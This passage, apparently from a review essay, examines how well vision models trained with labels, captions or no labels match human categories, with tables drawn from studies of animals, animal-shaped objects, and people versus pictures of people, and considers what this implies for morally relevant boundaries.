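For example, suppose people put a cow at distance 1 from a horse and 5 from a mug, and the horse at 6 from the mug. If a model has three unnamed points with the same distances, the correct pairing has a mismatch of 0 (counting each pair of objects once). Swapping the cow and the horse gives a mismatch of 2, and swapping the cow and the mug gives 50. Now suppose the model puts both animals at 5.5 from the mug. The correct pairing and the one that swaps the animals both have a mismatch of 0.5, so the method can identify the mug but can't distinguish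 the cow from the horse. RSA would give this second model a correlation of 0.98.

The search can settle on a pairing that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times for each model and reported both the pairing with the least mismatch and the pairing with the most correct matches. Choosing the second requires knowing the right answers, so it is a generous measure of how much human-like structure a model has. They scored each pairing by the share of objects matched to themselves and by the share matched to any object in the same broad category.

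### Broad agreement without fine agreement

The matching test clearly distinguished the kinds of training, which RSA barely did. The matching figures below come from the more generous measure, but the higher CLIP figures also hold for the pairing with the least mismatch.

| Training | Correlation (RSA) | Objects matched to themselves | Objects matched to the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | about 0.4 | about 10% for most | over 40% for most |
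| Contrastive or clustering, no labels | about 0.4 | 1.46% at best | about 25% |
| The same, then labels | about 0.45 | about 10% for most | over 40% for most |
| Captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 10% for most, about 20% for the best | over 40% for most, about 50% for the best |
| Masked autoencoder, no labels | about 0.1 | chance | about 15% (chance) |

One CLIP model matched 26.2% of the 1,854 objects to themselves, or about 486, and its wrong matches tended to be similar objects. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR matched none when Takahashi and colleagues used the pairing with the least mismatch. Even its five most likely candidates for an object rarely included that object or a similar one.

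The best label-free model was SEER, which learned from about a billion Instagram pictures. It correctly matched 27 objects, or 1.46%. Takahashi and colleagues describe this as chance level, which seems slightly harsh, since random pairing would match one object on average and about five in the best of 500 attempts. But models trained with labels or captions matched far more.

The missing labels probably explain most of this gap. Two of the SimCLR networks reached about 10% after further training with labels on the same ImageNet pictures. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because one of the best CLIP models, a ResNet-50, was trained on only 12 million captioned images, compared with SEER's billion. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically control for architecture or training data, but an earlier comparison is consistent with missing labels being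 the main cause. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with human judgments, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

How closely a model matches people also depends on the task people are given. Takahashi and colleagues argue that the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by what things are instead of how they look, which favours models that have learned from language. A label-free model might come closer to people's judgments of visual resemblance.

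A network that fails to match objects may still contain the relevant information. The method uses raw distances, so a distinction the network gives little weight will hardly improve the match. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a linear transformation learned from one set of human responses brought networks substantially closer to people on two other sets, which suggests that the networks already contained at least some of the distinctions.

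### Similar groups, arranged differently

Label-free models did much better when Takahashi and colleagues grouped the embeddings by hierarchical clustering and compared the groups with human categories. The contrastive and SwAV-trained models scored about as well as those trained with labels, and adding labels helped only slightly. A network trained without category names can therefore group most animals together and most vehicles together about as reliably as one trained on a thousand names.

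These models form human-like groups but match only about 25% of objects to the right category, against 40% or more for models trained with labels. The clustering and matching results probably differ because the two tests use different information. The clustering test measures whether animals are grouped with animals and tools with tools. The matching method has to identify which group is the animals, using only the distances within and between groups. A model that formed all the right groups but placed animals closer to food or toys than people do would score well on clustering and poorly on matching. For moral purposes, the arrangement of groups could matter as much as their membership, because it affects which group an unfamiliar thing falls into.

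A second experiment from the same laboratory also found human-like grouping. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, trained a small network with SimCLR on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, then tested it on categories it had not seen. They averaged the embeddings of ten examples from each new category and assigned every other picture to the nearest average. The network tended to confuse categories that people consider related, such as different large carnivores. They also compared its error patterns with those of 2,750 people who had sorted pictures into ten categories as quickly as they could, and concluded that the two were well aligned. Like a nearest-neighbour test, this method can't give extra weight to useful features. The agreement with hurried human errors fits the idea that label-free models capture how things look to people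 at first sight.

Unlike the other label-free models, the masked autoencoder matched human categories poorly. Its correlation with human distances was about 0.1, its category matching was at chance, and its clusters scored low. Adding labels raised the correlation only to about 0.25. However, a linear probe that Kaiming He and colleagues trained on a larger masked autoencoder did well on ImageNet, so masked-image training does capture differences between categories. Those differences apparently contribute little to the model's distances between objects. That would make sense for a model trained to fill in missing pixels, which must represent colour, lighting and position in detail whether or not they indicate what an object is. Label-free models can therefore group objects in very different ways, and a finding about SimCLR may not hold for a masked autoencoder.

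### The same choices for different reasons

A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 doesn't show which properties a model and people have in common. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) argues more generally that research on model similarity mostly establishes whether representations overlap and reveals little about what the shared part captures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) gives a partial answer, based on an analysis of more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and objectives. The dimensions that recur across networks encode semantic properties (what a thing is) as well as simple image statistics.

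In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared the properties directly. They applied the odd-one-out experiment to a network. For each of 20 million sets of three photographs, they found the two that the network represented as most similar and recorded the third as the odd one out. They then fitted the same kind of embedding to the network's results as to the human choices. The fitting procedure favours dimensions that apply to few objects and allows no negative values, which makes each dimension easier to interpret. It produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

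Two raters sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear without knowing which came from people. Most human dimensions were semantic, while a much larger share of the network's were visual or mixed, such as roundness, greenness or a stringy look. The overall correlation was 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even those matches were partly superficial. One network dimension seemed to represent animals, yet some animal photographs scored very low on it, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Photographs of animals often contain such things, so the network may have learned an animal's typical surroundings along with the animal.

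Mahner and colleagues found that people and a neural network often made the same choice even when different dimensions had determined it. This could matter a good deal at the boundary between animals and objects. A dimension that responds to both animals and cages will sort ordinary photographs fairly well, because the two often appear together, but it would fail on an empty cage or on an animal in a place where animals seldom appear. Agreement on typical photographs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones.

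The main network in this analysis, VGG-16, learned from ImageNet labels, so the result gives only a hypothesis about label-free models, though a plausible one. VGG-16 relied heavily on appearance even though training on labels rewards a network for representing what a thing is. CLIP, which learns from captions, relied on visual properties less than VGG-16 but more than people did. If language reduces the reliance on appearance, a model trained with neither labels nor captions should rely on it at least as much as VGG-16 did.

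### Faces and animals in label-free networks

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) provide more direct evidence on animals and faces. They compared eight ResNet-50 networks with two regions of the human brain: the fusiform face area, which responds most strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds most strongly to scenes. Each network was trained on ImageNet pictures with a different label-free method, such as SimCLR or SwAV.

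Neuroscientists find the brain's face area by showing people faces, objects and scenes and looking for tissue that responds most to the faces. Janini and Cichy applied the same procedure to the units of each network, then checked the selected units on two further sets of pictures. In the final stage of the trained networks, about 3.6% of units responded reliably more to faces than to anything else. An untrained network had no such units, so the preference came from training, not from the network's design.

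They then showed 5,152 pictures of 40 kinds to the networks and to 32 people in a brain scanner. Across the 40 kinds, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the face area, and the average response of the scene units correlated at 0.93 with that of the place area. Without the preferred category, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.83, so the units' relative responses to the other kinds of picture also resembled those of the brain regions.

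In both the brain and the networks, the face-selective parts responded more to animals than to inanimate objects, large or small. The networks developed this sensitivity to animacy without labels, but part of it depends on features that inanimate objects can also have. Janini and Cichy also used scrambled versions of the pictures, which kept some of the original texture and coarse form but which people couldn't identify. Both the face area and the networks' face units still responded more to scrambled animals than to scrambled objects. Both also preferred round objects and curvy textures to angular ones. An inanimate object with the right curves and textures might therefore get an animal-like response from these units.

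The networks responded differently from the brain to unusual faces. The human face area responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, but only one of the eight networks did, and four responded more to objects. The face area also responded more to pictures of eyes alone than to objects. Four networks did the same, but three responded more to objects. Shrinking a picture and surrounding it with grey also had a large effect on the networks. In the brain, whether a picture showed a face or an object affected the response more than its size did, but this was true of the face units in only four networks.

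Janini and Cichy used labelled pictures to find the face units, so their experiment, like a successful probe, shows that the networks distinguish faces from other things. It doesn't show how much this distinction affects a network's overall distances between pictures, to which the other 96% of units also contribute. A label-free model could have units that respond to faces and still group a portrait with other framed objects.

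### Which boundaries the objects can test

THINGS contains few of the cases that matter most at morally important boundaries. Takahashi and colleagues based their category scores on 20 broad categories, which contain 1,283 of the dataset's 1,854 objects. Three categories cover living things and their parts (animals, plants and body parts), and two cover food and drink. The other 15 cover manufactured things: toys, weapons, tools, furniture, home decor, containers, clothing, clothing accessories, vehicles, car parts, musical instruments, sports equipment, medical equipment, office supplies and electronic devices.

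None of the 20 categories is for people. The database includes "man", "woman" and "face", but Hebart and colleagues excluded words for people in particular roles, such as "doctor", and for family relationships, such as "father". They also excluded words for ethnic origin or skin colour, and avoided human faces in pictures of other things because faces attract so much attention. "Man" and "woman" presumably fall outside all the categories, in which case a model could group them with apes or with furniture without changing its category scores.

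The selection rules allow dolls and statues, but a doll would probably count as a toy, so a model would get credit for grouping it with toy cars and no penalty for also placing it beside a woman. The rules do not mention death, and the concepts name kinds of thing rather than their condition, so a dead bird still counts as a bird. The closest the categories come to separating the living from the dead is the distinction between animal and food, which would separate a live chicken from a roast one. The categories do not distinguish children from adults.

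Hebart and colleagues also removed many doubtful cases when they chose their concepts, dropping 630 because people named the pictures inconsistently. This makes sense for a database of recognisable objects, but things that people find hard to name are often the ones whose category is in question.

The concepts include many clear cases of animals and objects. About 11% are animate, counting humans and human body parts, so about a fifth of all pairs combine an animate thing with an inanimate one. A model that failed to separate the two would correlate much less with human distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks represent animals and food well, but royal and sports-related objects less well, so agreement may be better than average at this boundary, at least for typical animals.

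Doubtful cases have much less influence on the score, because each of *n* objects appears in only 2/*n* of the pairs. The table shows how a correlation of 0.4 would change if some objects' distances lost all relation to the human ones and the rest stayed the same.

| Objects misplaced, out of 1,854 | Share of pairs affected | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.3996 |
| 2 | 0.22% | 0.399 |
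| 10 | 1.1% | 0.396 |

Ten completely misplaced objects would lower the correlation by only 0.004, less than a tenth of the gap between label-free models and those with labels added. A model that placed both "man" and "woman" at random would have almost the same correlation as one that placed them exactly where people do. A mistake about a single pair, such as a man and a statue of a man, would affect one distance in 1.7 million.

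The human data are also sparse for individual pairs of objects. The 4.7 million choices include each pair about eight times on average, so the fitted embedding estimates a pair's similarity partly from choices about other objects. It can give a reliable overall picture of how people group things while leaving uncertainty about any one pair.

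## Animals and objects shaped like animals

In most photographs, whatever looks like an animal is one, so a model could separate animals from objects by appearance alone. Objects made to look like animals can be used to test whether it does. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, assembled 27 pictures in nine sets, each with an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The lookalike has the same size and function as the ordinary object and resembles the animal only in appearance.

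Bracci and colleagues compared people, brains and networks with two idealised tables, which Duyck and colleagues later used as well. The *object table* counts objects shaped like animals as objects, and the *animal table* counts them as animals. The tables correlate at only 0.07, so a system can match one closely without matching the other.

### Judgment, visual cortex and networks

To measure human judgment, the researchers asked volunteers to arrange all 27 pictures on a screen by similarity and let them decide for themselves what made two things similar. The networks were VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet labels. The table lists the correlations with each idealised table, using the final layer for the networks.

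| | Object table | Animal table |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People noticed both what the animal-shaped objects were and what they resembled, but gave more weight to what they were. The networks' final layers reflected only what the objects were. ImageNet's labels are a thousand specific names, about 40% of them for animals, with no label for "animal" or "object", so the networks had learned this division without being taught it directly.

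Brain scans of 16 people gave the opposite result. In ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects, the response to a cow-shaped mug was more like the response to a cow than to an ordinary mug. In the scanner, participants reported whether each picture showed a living animal in one task and whether it looked like an animal in the other. The task made no measurable difference, so the response to the mug was closer to that for a cow even when people correctly answered that the mug was not a living animal.

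The front part of the region still responded slightly differently to lookalikes and real animals, but its activity contained more information about which animal a lookalike resembled than about which object it was. Its response to a duck-shaped kettle was more similar to its response to a duck than to its responses to other animals, but not reliably more similar to its response to a kettle than to its responses to other objects.

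Both networks, by contrast, placed a lookalike closer to the animal it resembled than to other animals, and closer to its own kind of object than to other objects. Their embeddings therefore captured the kettle's likeness to a duck, but whatever made the kettle similar to objects in general outweighed it.

Training on labels may be part of the reason. In both networks, the correlation with the animal table rose to about 0.2 in the late stages, then fell to zero at the final stage, which produces a score for each label. Representing a duck's shape doesn't help a network produce the correct label if that label is "kettle". A label-free model has no stage that produces label scores, so it might give more weight to animal appearance than these networks do. But both networks correlated more strongly with the object table than with the animal table at every stage, so labels at the final stage can't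 be the whole explanation.

### The first quarter of a second

Chiu-Yueh Chen and colleagues made scalp recordings, which can show when the response to a lookalike changes, unlike a brain scan of this kind, which averages activity over several seconds. They showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people, for half a second each. For each moment in the recordings, they trained a simple classifier to use the electrical signals to distinguish two kinds of picture. The worse the classifier did, the more alike the brain's responses to the two kinds were.

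The classifier's accuracy at separating animals from ordinary objects first peaked about 104 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and peaked higher at about 160 milliseconds. It separated lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well, with a first peak at 108 milliseconds. It was much less accurate at separating lookalikes from animals, especially between 80 and 272 milliseconds. The lookalikes moved towards a position between animals and ordinary objects only later, and the question participants were answering made no difference until then. When asked whether a lookalike was a living animal, participants gave the right answer in 93.4% of the recorded responses, on average about 0.7 seconds after the picture appeared.

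*Why is a raven like a writing desk?* describes four behavioural studies of things whose appearance conflicts with their category. People miscategorised such things under conditions thought to cut short recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. People classify lookalikes as the networks do partly because people usually have time to correct their first impressions.

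### Giving a network the human bias

Duyck and colleagues studied what would make a network group lookalikes with animals, as visual cortex does. Their 99 test images included the 27 from the earlier study. Most of their networks were versions of AlexNet, which has eight layers. They retrained the last two layers of one copy to put animals and lookalikes in one category and objects in the other, and retrained another copy to put the lookalikes with the objects. None of the test images were used in the training.

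They then tested five explanations for why ordinary networks lack the human bias. The table shows all the results. The distances are averages, scaled so that the mean distance across all pairs of images in each network is 1.

| Network | Correlation with object table | Correlation with animal table | Distance from lookalikes to animals | Distance from lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
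| AlexNet, ImageNet labels | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Retrained: lookalikes count as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Retrained: lookalikes count as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Retrained: animals and objects, no lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Retrained: faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Trained to rely on shape | 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
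| Trained on everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| With feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Only the network that had learned to count lookalikes as animals acquired the human bias. It also matched the front part of the visual region better than the original network did, with a correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.08. That comparison used only the 27 images for which brain data existed.

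The first explanation was that people are especially sensitive to the difference between animals and objects, or to faces and bodies, whereas ImageNet has no labels for any of these. If so, training a network on either distinction should have produced the bias. Instead, both retrained networks put the lookalikes even closer to objects than the original network did, and the one trained to tell animals from objects also moved them significantly further from animals. A network can therefore learn a sharper boundary between animals and objects and end up further from human perception.

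Duyck and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained to rely more on shape still grouped the lookalikes with objects. They tested it because networks might rely on texture where people rely on shape. A cow-shaped mug has the texture of a mug, so a network that relied more on shape might group the mug with animals. The AlexNet was trained on pictures with altered textures, which made texture useless for identifying objects. In earlier tests, this training had raised the share of decisions based on shape from about 43% to 73%.

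ImageNet's categories are also odd ones for a person to learn, because they include many breeds of dog. Ecoset, a collection with 565 categories chosen for how often people talk about them, is closer to everyday experience. Training on it made almost no difference, and neither did adding feedback connections that let later layers influence earlier ones. Scalp recordings had already made feedback an unlikely explanation for the human bias, which appears before feedback has had much time to act.

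The last explanation was language. CLIP, which learned from captions, was the only one of these alternatives that changed the result much. In CLIP, the lookalikes were equally far from animals and objects, and it matched the two tables about equally well. Duyck and colleagues also tried an image-captioning program based on CLIP. The program described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, and they judged that it recognised four of the nine original lookalikes as animal-shaped objects. It captioned another "A large owl is sitting on a table".

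CLIP's equal correlations with the two tables are consistent with two different arrangements of the lookalikes. Duyck and colleagues describe the lookalikes as being in the middle, and an ideal model that placed each one halfway between animals and objects would correlate at 0.74 with both tables. But a model that put lookalikes in a third group, as far from animals and objects as those are from each other, would also correlate equally with both, at 0.63. This second model would have learned a category for animal-shaped objects, which describes a cow-shaped mug better than a position halfway between animal and object does. Telling the two arrangements apart requires comparing the lookalikes' distances from animals and ordinary objects with the distance between those two groups.

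Duyck and colleagues conclude from these results that learning to treat lookalikes as animals is crucial to the human bias. Children encounter cuddly toys and animal-shaped rattles very early, often before they see the real animals, and adults may reward them for naming the animal. The evidence for this account comes mostly from ruling out other explanations, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives was. The successful network also shows only that such training is sufficient to produce the bias. Duyck and colleagues accept that children might learn the same thing without explicit teaching, or that evolution might have produced the bias because missing a predator is so dangerous.

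The retrained networks with two categories have only two output numbers, so any two images are either perfectly alike or perfectly opposed in the final layer, and a lookalike can't fall in between. The layer before doesn't have this restriction, and the main results there were similar but weaker.

### What a label-free network did

Duyck and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained by contrastive learning, without labels. Like networks trained on faces and on videos of human actions, it showed no animal bias. This is direct evidence that training without labels does not automatically produce the grouping found in visual cortex. The lack of an animal bias does not establish that the network grouped lookalikes with objects, since CLIP also lacked that bias but did not favour objects.

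There is some reason to expect a label-free network to group animal-shaped objects with other objects. The contrastive loss trains it to match views of the same photograph, and views of a cow-shaped mug may share a glaze, a handle and a table top with views of other mugs. If the developmental account is right, the network also lacks the experience that gives children their bias. Its training connects a toy cow with a real one only through their visual similarities.

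The face units that Janini and Cichy found in label-free networks, however, suggest that these networks might group lookalikes with animals, since the units favoured animals and the curvy textures that many lookalikes have. But these units were only a small share of each network, so a label-free model could well contain a strong signal of animal appearance and still group the cow-shaped mug with other mugs.

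For a 2024 competition, the team behind Brain-Score, a platform that tests how well models predict brain activity, ran the test of Duyck and colleagues on a varied collection of models and found a consistent object bias. The bias is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to AlexNet, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing labels.

### Departing from perception without being wrong

Nearly all these networks group the cow-shaped mug with objects, whereas visual cortex groups it with animals. The mug is an object, and people classify it as one when they have a moment to think. A difference between a model and human perception is therefore not necessarily an error. In this case, retraining a network to match the brain more closely would make it worse at representing what things are.

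The networks may still have reached the right answer for a poor reason. Bracci and colleagues compared the raw pixels of their pictures and found that each lookalike resembled its own object more than it resembled other objects, but didn't resemble its own animal more than other animals. Simple visual similarity therefore helped the networks recognise that a cow-shaped mug is a mug. It can't account for the whole grouping, because primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features, matched neither table. Still, a network could rely on features of intermediate complexity, such as smooth, hard surfaces, and so classify the mug correctly but possibly get a tortoise wrong.

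Even a correct judgment about what something probably is doesn't settle how to treat it. Suppose that overlooking an animal is *C* times as bad as showing needless concern for an object, and that *p* is the probability that the thing is an animal. Treating it as an object has an expected cost of *pC*, and treating it as an animal has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Treating it as an animal is therefore better whenever

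$$p > \frac{1}{1 + C}$$

If overlooking an animal is as bad as mistaking an object for one, the threshold for treating something as an animal is 50%. If overlooking an animal is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Bracci and colleagues explain the human bias similarly, except that the harm falls on the observer, who is much safer mistaking a bush for a lion than the reverse. A mowing machine loses a few seconds if it stops for a toy rabbit, but it kills a real rabbit if it doesn't stop. Here the bias of the visual cortex may guide action better than the considered judgment that most small brown shapes in the grass are clods of earth. An embedding doesn't encode how bad each mistake is, so its users have to specify that themselves.

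### Animals that do not look like animals

The experiments by Bracci and colleagues and by Duyck and colleagues included objects that look like animals but no animals that look like objects, although mistaking an animal for an object is the more serious error. A network could pass both tests by requiring strong evidence before grouping anything with animals, and then mistake a stick insect for an object. The raven studies did include animals that look inanimate. People found them difficult in much the same way as objects that look like animals, because visual information misled them or they didn't use all of it.

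The human visual system is a poor standard for some real animals too. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate things using people's brain activity, then applied it to the activity that pictures of 12 other animals had produced. Mammals scored as the most animate, and reptiles and insects as the least. On average, the classifier put reptiles and insects on the inanimate side.

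Thorat and colleagues found that two properties accounted for this order: how easily an animal can be recognised as an animal by sight, which the researchers measured partly with a label-trained network, and how far people believed the animal could think and feel. Each property contributed independently, and together they explained nearly all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. On this account, activity in visual cortex partly reflects beliefs about animals' minds. A model trained on photographs alone has no direct access to those beliefs, though it might learn visual features that correlate with them.

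In *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, Leys, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the ranking of animals comes largely from the brain's selectivity for faces and bodies, a rival explanation that requires no beliefs about minds. They recorded brain activity while people looked at the faces and bodies of 24 animals, from mammals to invertebrates, along with a few natural objects such as mushrooms. The difference between higher and lower animals was clearest at about 150 milliseconds, the same time as the difference between faces and bodies, while the distinction between animals and objects developed more slowly. They also cite earlier brain scans suggesting that animals rank higher the more their faces and bodies look like human ones.

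If that is right, a model trained without labels could learn a similar ranking from appearance alone, especially if its training photographs contain many people. The ranking would be a poor guide to which animals matter morally, because looking human isn't what makes an animal able to suffer. Under either explanation, a model that matched human visual cortex perfectly would tend to group some insects and reptiles with objects.

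### Newer models and better-controlled pictures

The lookalike studies tested label-trained networks with designs from 2012 to 2014 and only one label-free network, which has the oldest of those designs. Their image sets are also small, with nine lookalikes in one study and 33 in the other. Current label-free models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from far more photographs. How they place lookalikes seems to be an open question, but two studies from 2025 give some indication.

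*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of pictures built from the same small patches in different arrangements. A model can tell the two pictures apart only by using the overall arrangement of the patches. DINOv2 and the caption-trained EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2 were among the best, ahead of label-trained networks of similar accuracy. DINOv2 can therefore probably represent the overall form of a cow in a cow-shaped mug better than AlexNet can. The test doesn't show whether DINOv2 gives that form more weight than the handle and the glaze. The AlexNet trained to rely on shape still grouped lookalikes with objects, perhaps because a mug has a characteristic shape too.

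The other study, *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025), looked directly for the difference between real things and lookalikes. It used embeddings that text and images share, so it is evidence about models trained with language. It found a direction in the embedding space that runs from real examples towards lookalikes. Shifting the embedding of an alligator picture slightly towards real examples retrieved more real alligators from a large collection of captioned images, and shifting it slightly towards lookalikes retrieved more things that merely resemble alligators. Larger shifts towards lookalikes eventually left the category altogether. Human raters' judgments of 500 items in 16 categories followed the shifts.

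The same direction improved searches by description. When the researchers searched for "An image of a {object} look-alike", filling in the name of a thing, the score for the top five results rose from 0.37 to 0.72 after they applied a shift calculated without the item being tested. The embedding evidently contained the distinction, but the phrase alone didn't reliably retrieve look-alikes. If a label-free embedding has a similar direction, a probe trained on a few labelled examples could find it.

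Lookalikes separate what a thing is from how it looks, but they don't show which aspects of appearance matter. Animals differ from objects in curvature and texture, and some researchers have argued that curvature alone explains why people find animals quickly among objects. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, controlled for such features with pictures that look like an animal in one orientation and an object in another: a dog and a boot, a duck and an aeroplane, an elephant and a sofa, a sheep and a car, a rabbit and shoes, and a horse and a boat. Rotating a picture doesn't change its pixels or the curves and textures they form.

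In two of the eight experiments, people memorised five pictures and then had to find the one that had changed. They were about four percentage points more accurate when an animal had become an object, or the reverse, than when the new picture was of the same kind as the old one. In four other experiments, people searched for a target picture among several others. They were 79 to 124 milliseconds faster when the target was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when all the pictures were of one kind.

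Two further experiments tested other explanations. Featureless silhouettes with the same orientations and proportions gave an advantage of only 2 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero, so orientation was not responsible. Written words such as "dog" and "boot" gave no advantage either, which suggests that the effect depends on seeing the animal instead of thinking of its name. Boger and Firestone point out that the pictures also differ in whether they show something natural or manufactured. Testing rocks and trees, which are natural but not animals, could separate the two explanations.

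These experiments tested only people, and they covered only looking like an animal, one of the five dimensions in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*. But the pictures would make a useful test for label-free models. A researcher could embed the dog upright, embed it again after rotating it into the boot, and check whether its nearest neighbours change from animals to objects. If they don't, the model's grouping of ordinary animals probably depends on textures and curves. The test would not suit a model trained to ignore rotation, which would tend to give the dog and the boot the same embedding.

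## People and images of people

A cow-shaped mug differs from a cow in material, surface and size, and a camera records at least some of those differences. A life-size photograph of a person may look almost the same on camera as the person does. A machine that moves among people has to tell the two apart, because only the person can be injured. For other purposes, a person and images of that person belong in the same category. Someone searching a photo library for a friend may want every picture of the friend, including drawings, just as Yudkowsky's art sorter might describe the painted Mona Lisa as smiling.

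A vision model receives only images, so even a real pedestrian reaches it as a picture. The model has to represent whether the camera was facing a person or a depiction of one. A depiction can fill the whole image, as in a scan of a painting, or form part of a scene, like a poster at a bus stop. A model trained without labels is probably much better at recognizing the scanned painting as a depiction than at recognizing the poster as one.

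### What the training task preserves

SimCLR's distortions can crop out a portrait's frame and can also remove other cues that it is a picture and not a person. Blurring can hide brush strokes or printing dots, and colour shifts can disguise faded ink. The network has to match views that contain these cues with views that lack them, so training discourages it from relying on them.

But none of the distortions turns a photograph into a pencil sketch. Both views of a sketch are still sketches, which helps the network match them and distinguish them from the photographs in the batch. Contrastive training also gives extra weight to rare shared attributes, at least in the ideal case that Huh and colleagues analysed. A contrastive model should therefore represent an unusual medium strongly when it fills the image.

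When a street scene includes a poster, one crop may contain only the printed face and the other only the pavement, so the two views don't share any sign that the face is a print. If this reasoning is right, a model trained without labels will separate sketches from photographs far better than it separates a man from a poster of a man.

### Grouping by medium

Evidence on depictions that fill the image fits this prediction. Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, clustered the embeddings of several frozen models and checked whether the clusters followed the medium of the pictures or the kind of thing they showed. One of their collections, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of thing, including people. They measured the overlap with normalised mutual information:

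$$\mathrm{NMI}(U,V) = \frac{2\, I(U,V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

Here *U* is an image's cluster and *V* is its medium or, in a separate calculation, its category. *H* is entropy, and *I* is the number of bits that knowing either *U* or *V* provides about the other. Suppose a collection contains a photograph and a sketch of a man, and a photograph and a sketch of a house. A model that puts the photographs in one cluster and the sketches in another scores 1 for medium and 0 for category.

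The table gives the scores for PACS and for OfficeHome, which shows objects in art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs.

| Model | Training | PACS, medium | PACS, category | OfficeHome, medium | OfficeHome, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | No labels | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
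| ResNet-50 | Labels | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

On PACS, all four models grouped pictures by medium much more than by category, so a sketch of a man tends to share a cluster with sketches of other things instead of with photographs of men. That separation is correct if the aim is to detect whether a person is present, but the models make it using surface differences. Grouping by medium seems to weaken when those differences shrink. On OfficeHome, where two of the four media are photographic, no model scored above 0.38 for medium, and the masked autoencoder's score fell to 0.10 from 0.71 on PACS. A life-size photograph of a person on a bus is closer to these cases than to a pencil sketch, so the models may not separate it reliably from a real person.

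The scores combine all categories, so they don't show where the models put people. The models also differ in architecture and training data. Thomas and Ghadiyaram averaged the embeddings of image patches for the two label-free models, which may give more weight to texture, but used a single summary embedding for CLIP.

Other experiments confirm that label-free embeddings contain information about style. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used DINO to compress each of ten art styles into a single synthetic image that can help train a classifier, even though DINO had learned almost entirely from pictures of the real world. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026), which counts CLIP as self-supervised, found that CLIP's features identified the style and genre of paintings better than DINO's did, and that a linear probe on CLIP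 gave the best results. Yet CLIP's clusters follow the medium no more closely than DINOv2's, so CLIP seems to contain a good deal of information about style that has little influence on the overall distances between its embeddings.

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, which also used CLIP, comes closest to testing realness itself. It used about 1,200 pictures, 700 of them lookalikes such as toys, sculptures and drawings. Sorting them by the direction from real things towards lookalikes in CLIP's embedding space was correct for 88% of the pictures, compared with 81% for the best pair of written descriptions. Always answering "lookalike" would have scored about 58%.

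The researchers sorted each category with a direction calculated from the others, so that direction must capture something that lookalikes of different things have in common. It could plausibly also separate a woman from a waxwork, but none of the 16 categories was people. Whether a label-free model has such a direction for people seems to be an open question. A good test would use photographs of a person, a poster of the same person and a mannequin in the same clothes, all taken in the same place so that the background could not distinguish them.

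### When a drawing counts as the real thing

Computer-vision researchers usually treat sensitivity to the medium as a weakness. Two widely used benchmarks, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain renditions of things from ImageNet's categories, and a model succeeds when it gives a drawing the same label as the thing it depicts. OpenAI describes them as tests of robustness to sketches, cartoons and statues. *DINOv2* (2023) reports scores on both as measures of robustness and presents the model's ability to handle the change from photograph to drawing as a strength.

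This makes sense for a program that has to recognise an elephant in any picture. But the benchmarks have no label for "a drawing of an elephant", so a model can't score higher by noticing that no elephant is present. They also don't require a model to discard information about the medium. An embedding can have one feature for the elephant and another for the medium, and a classifier can ignore the second. DINOv2 appears to work somewhat like this, since it does well with drawings but also groups the pictures in PACS by medium.

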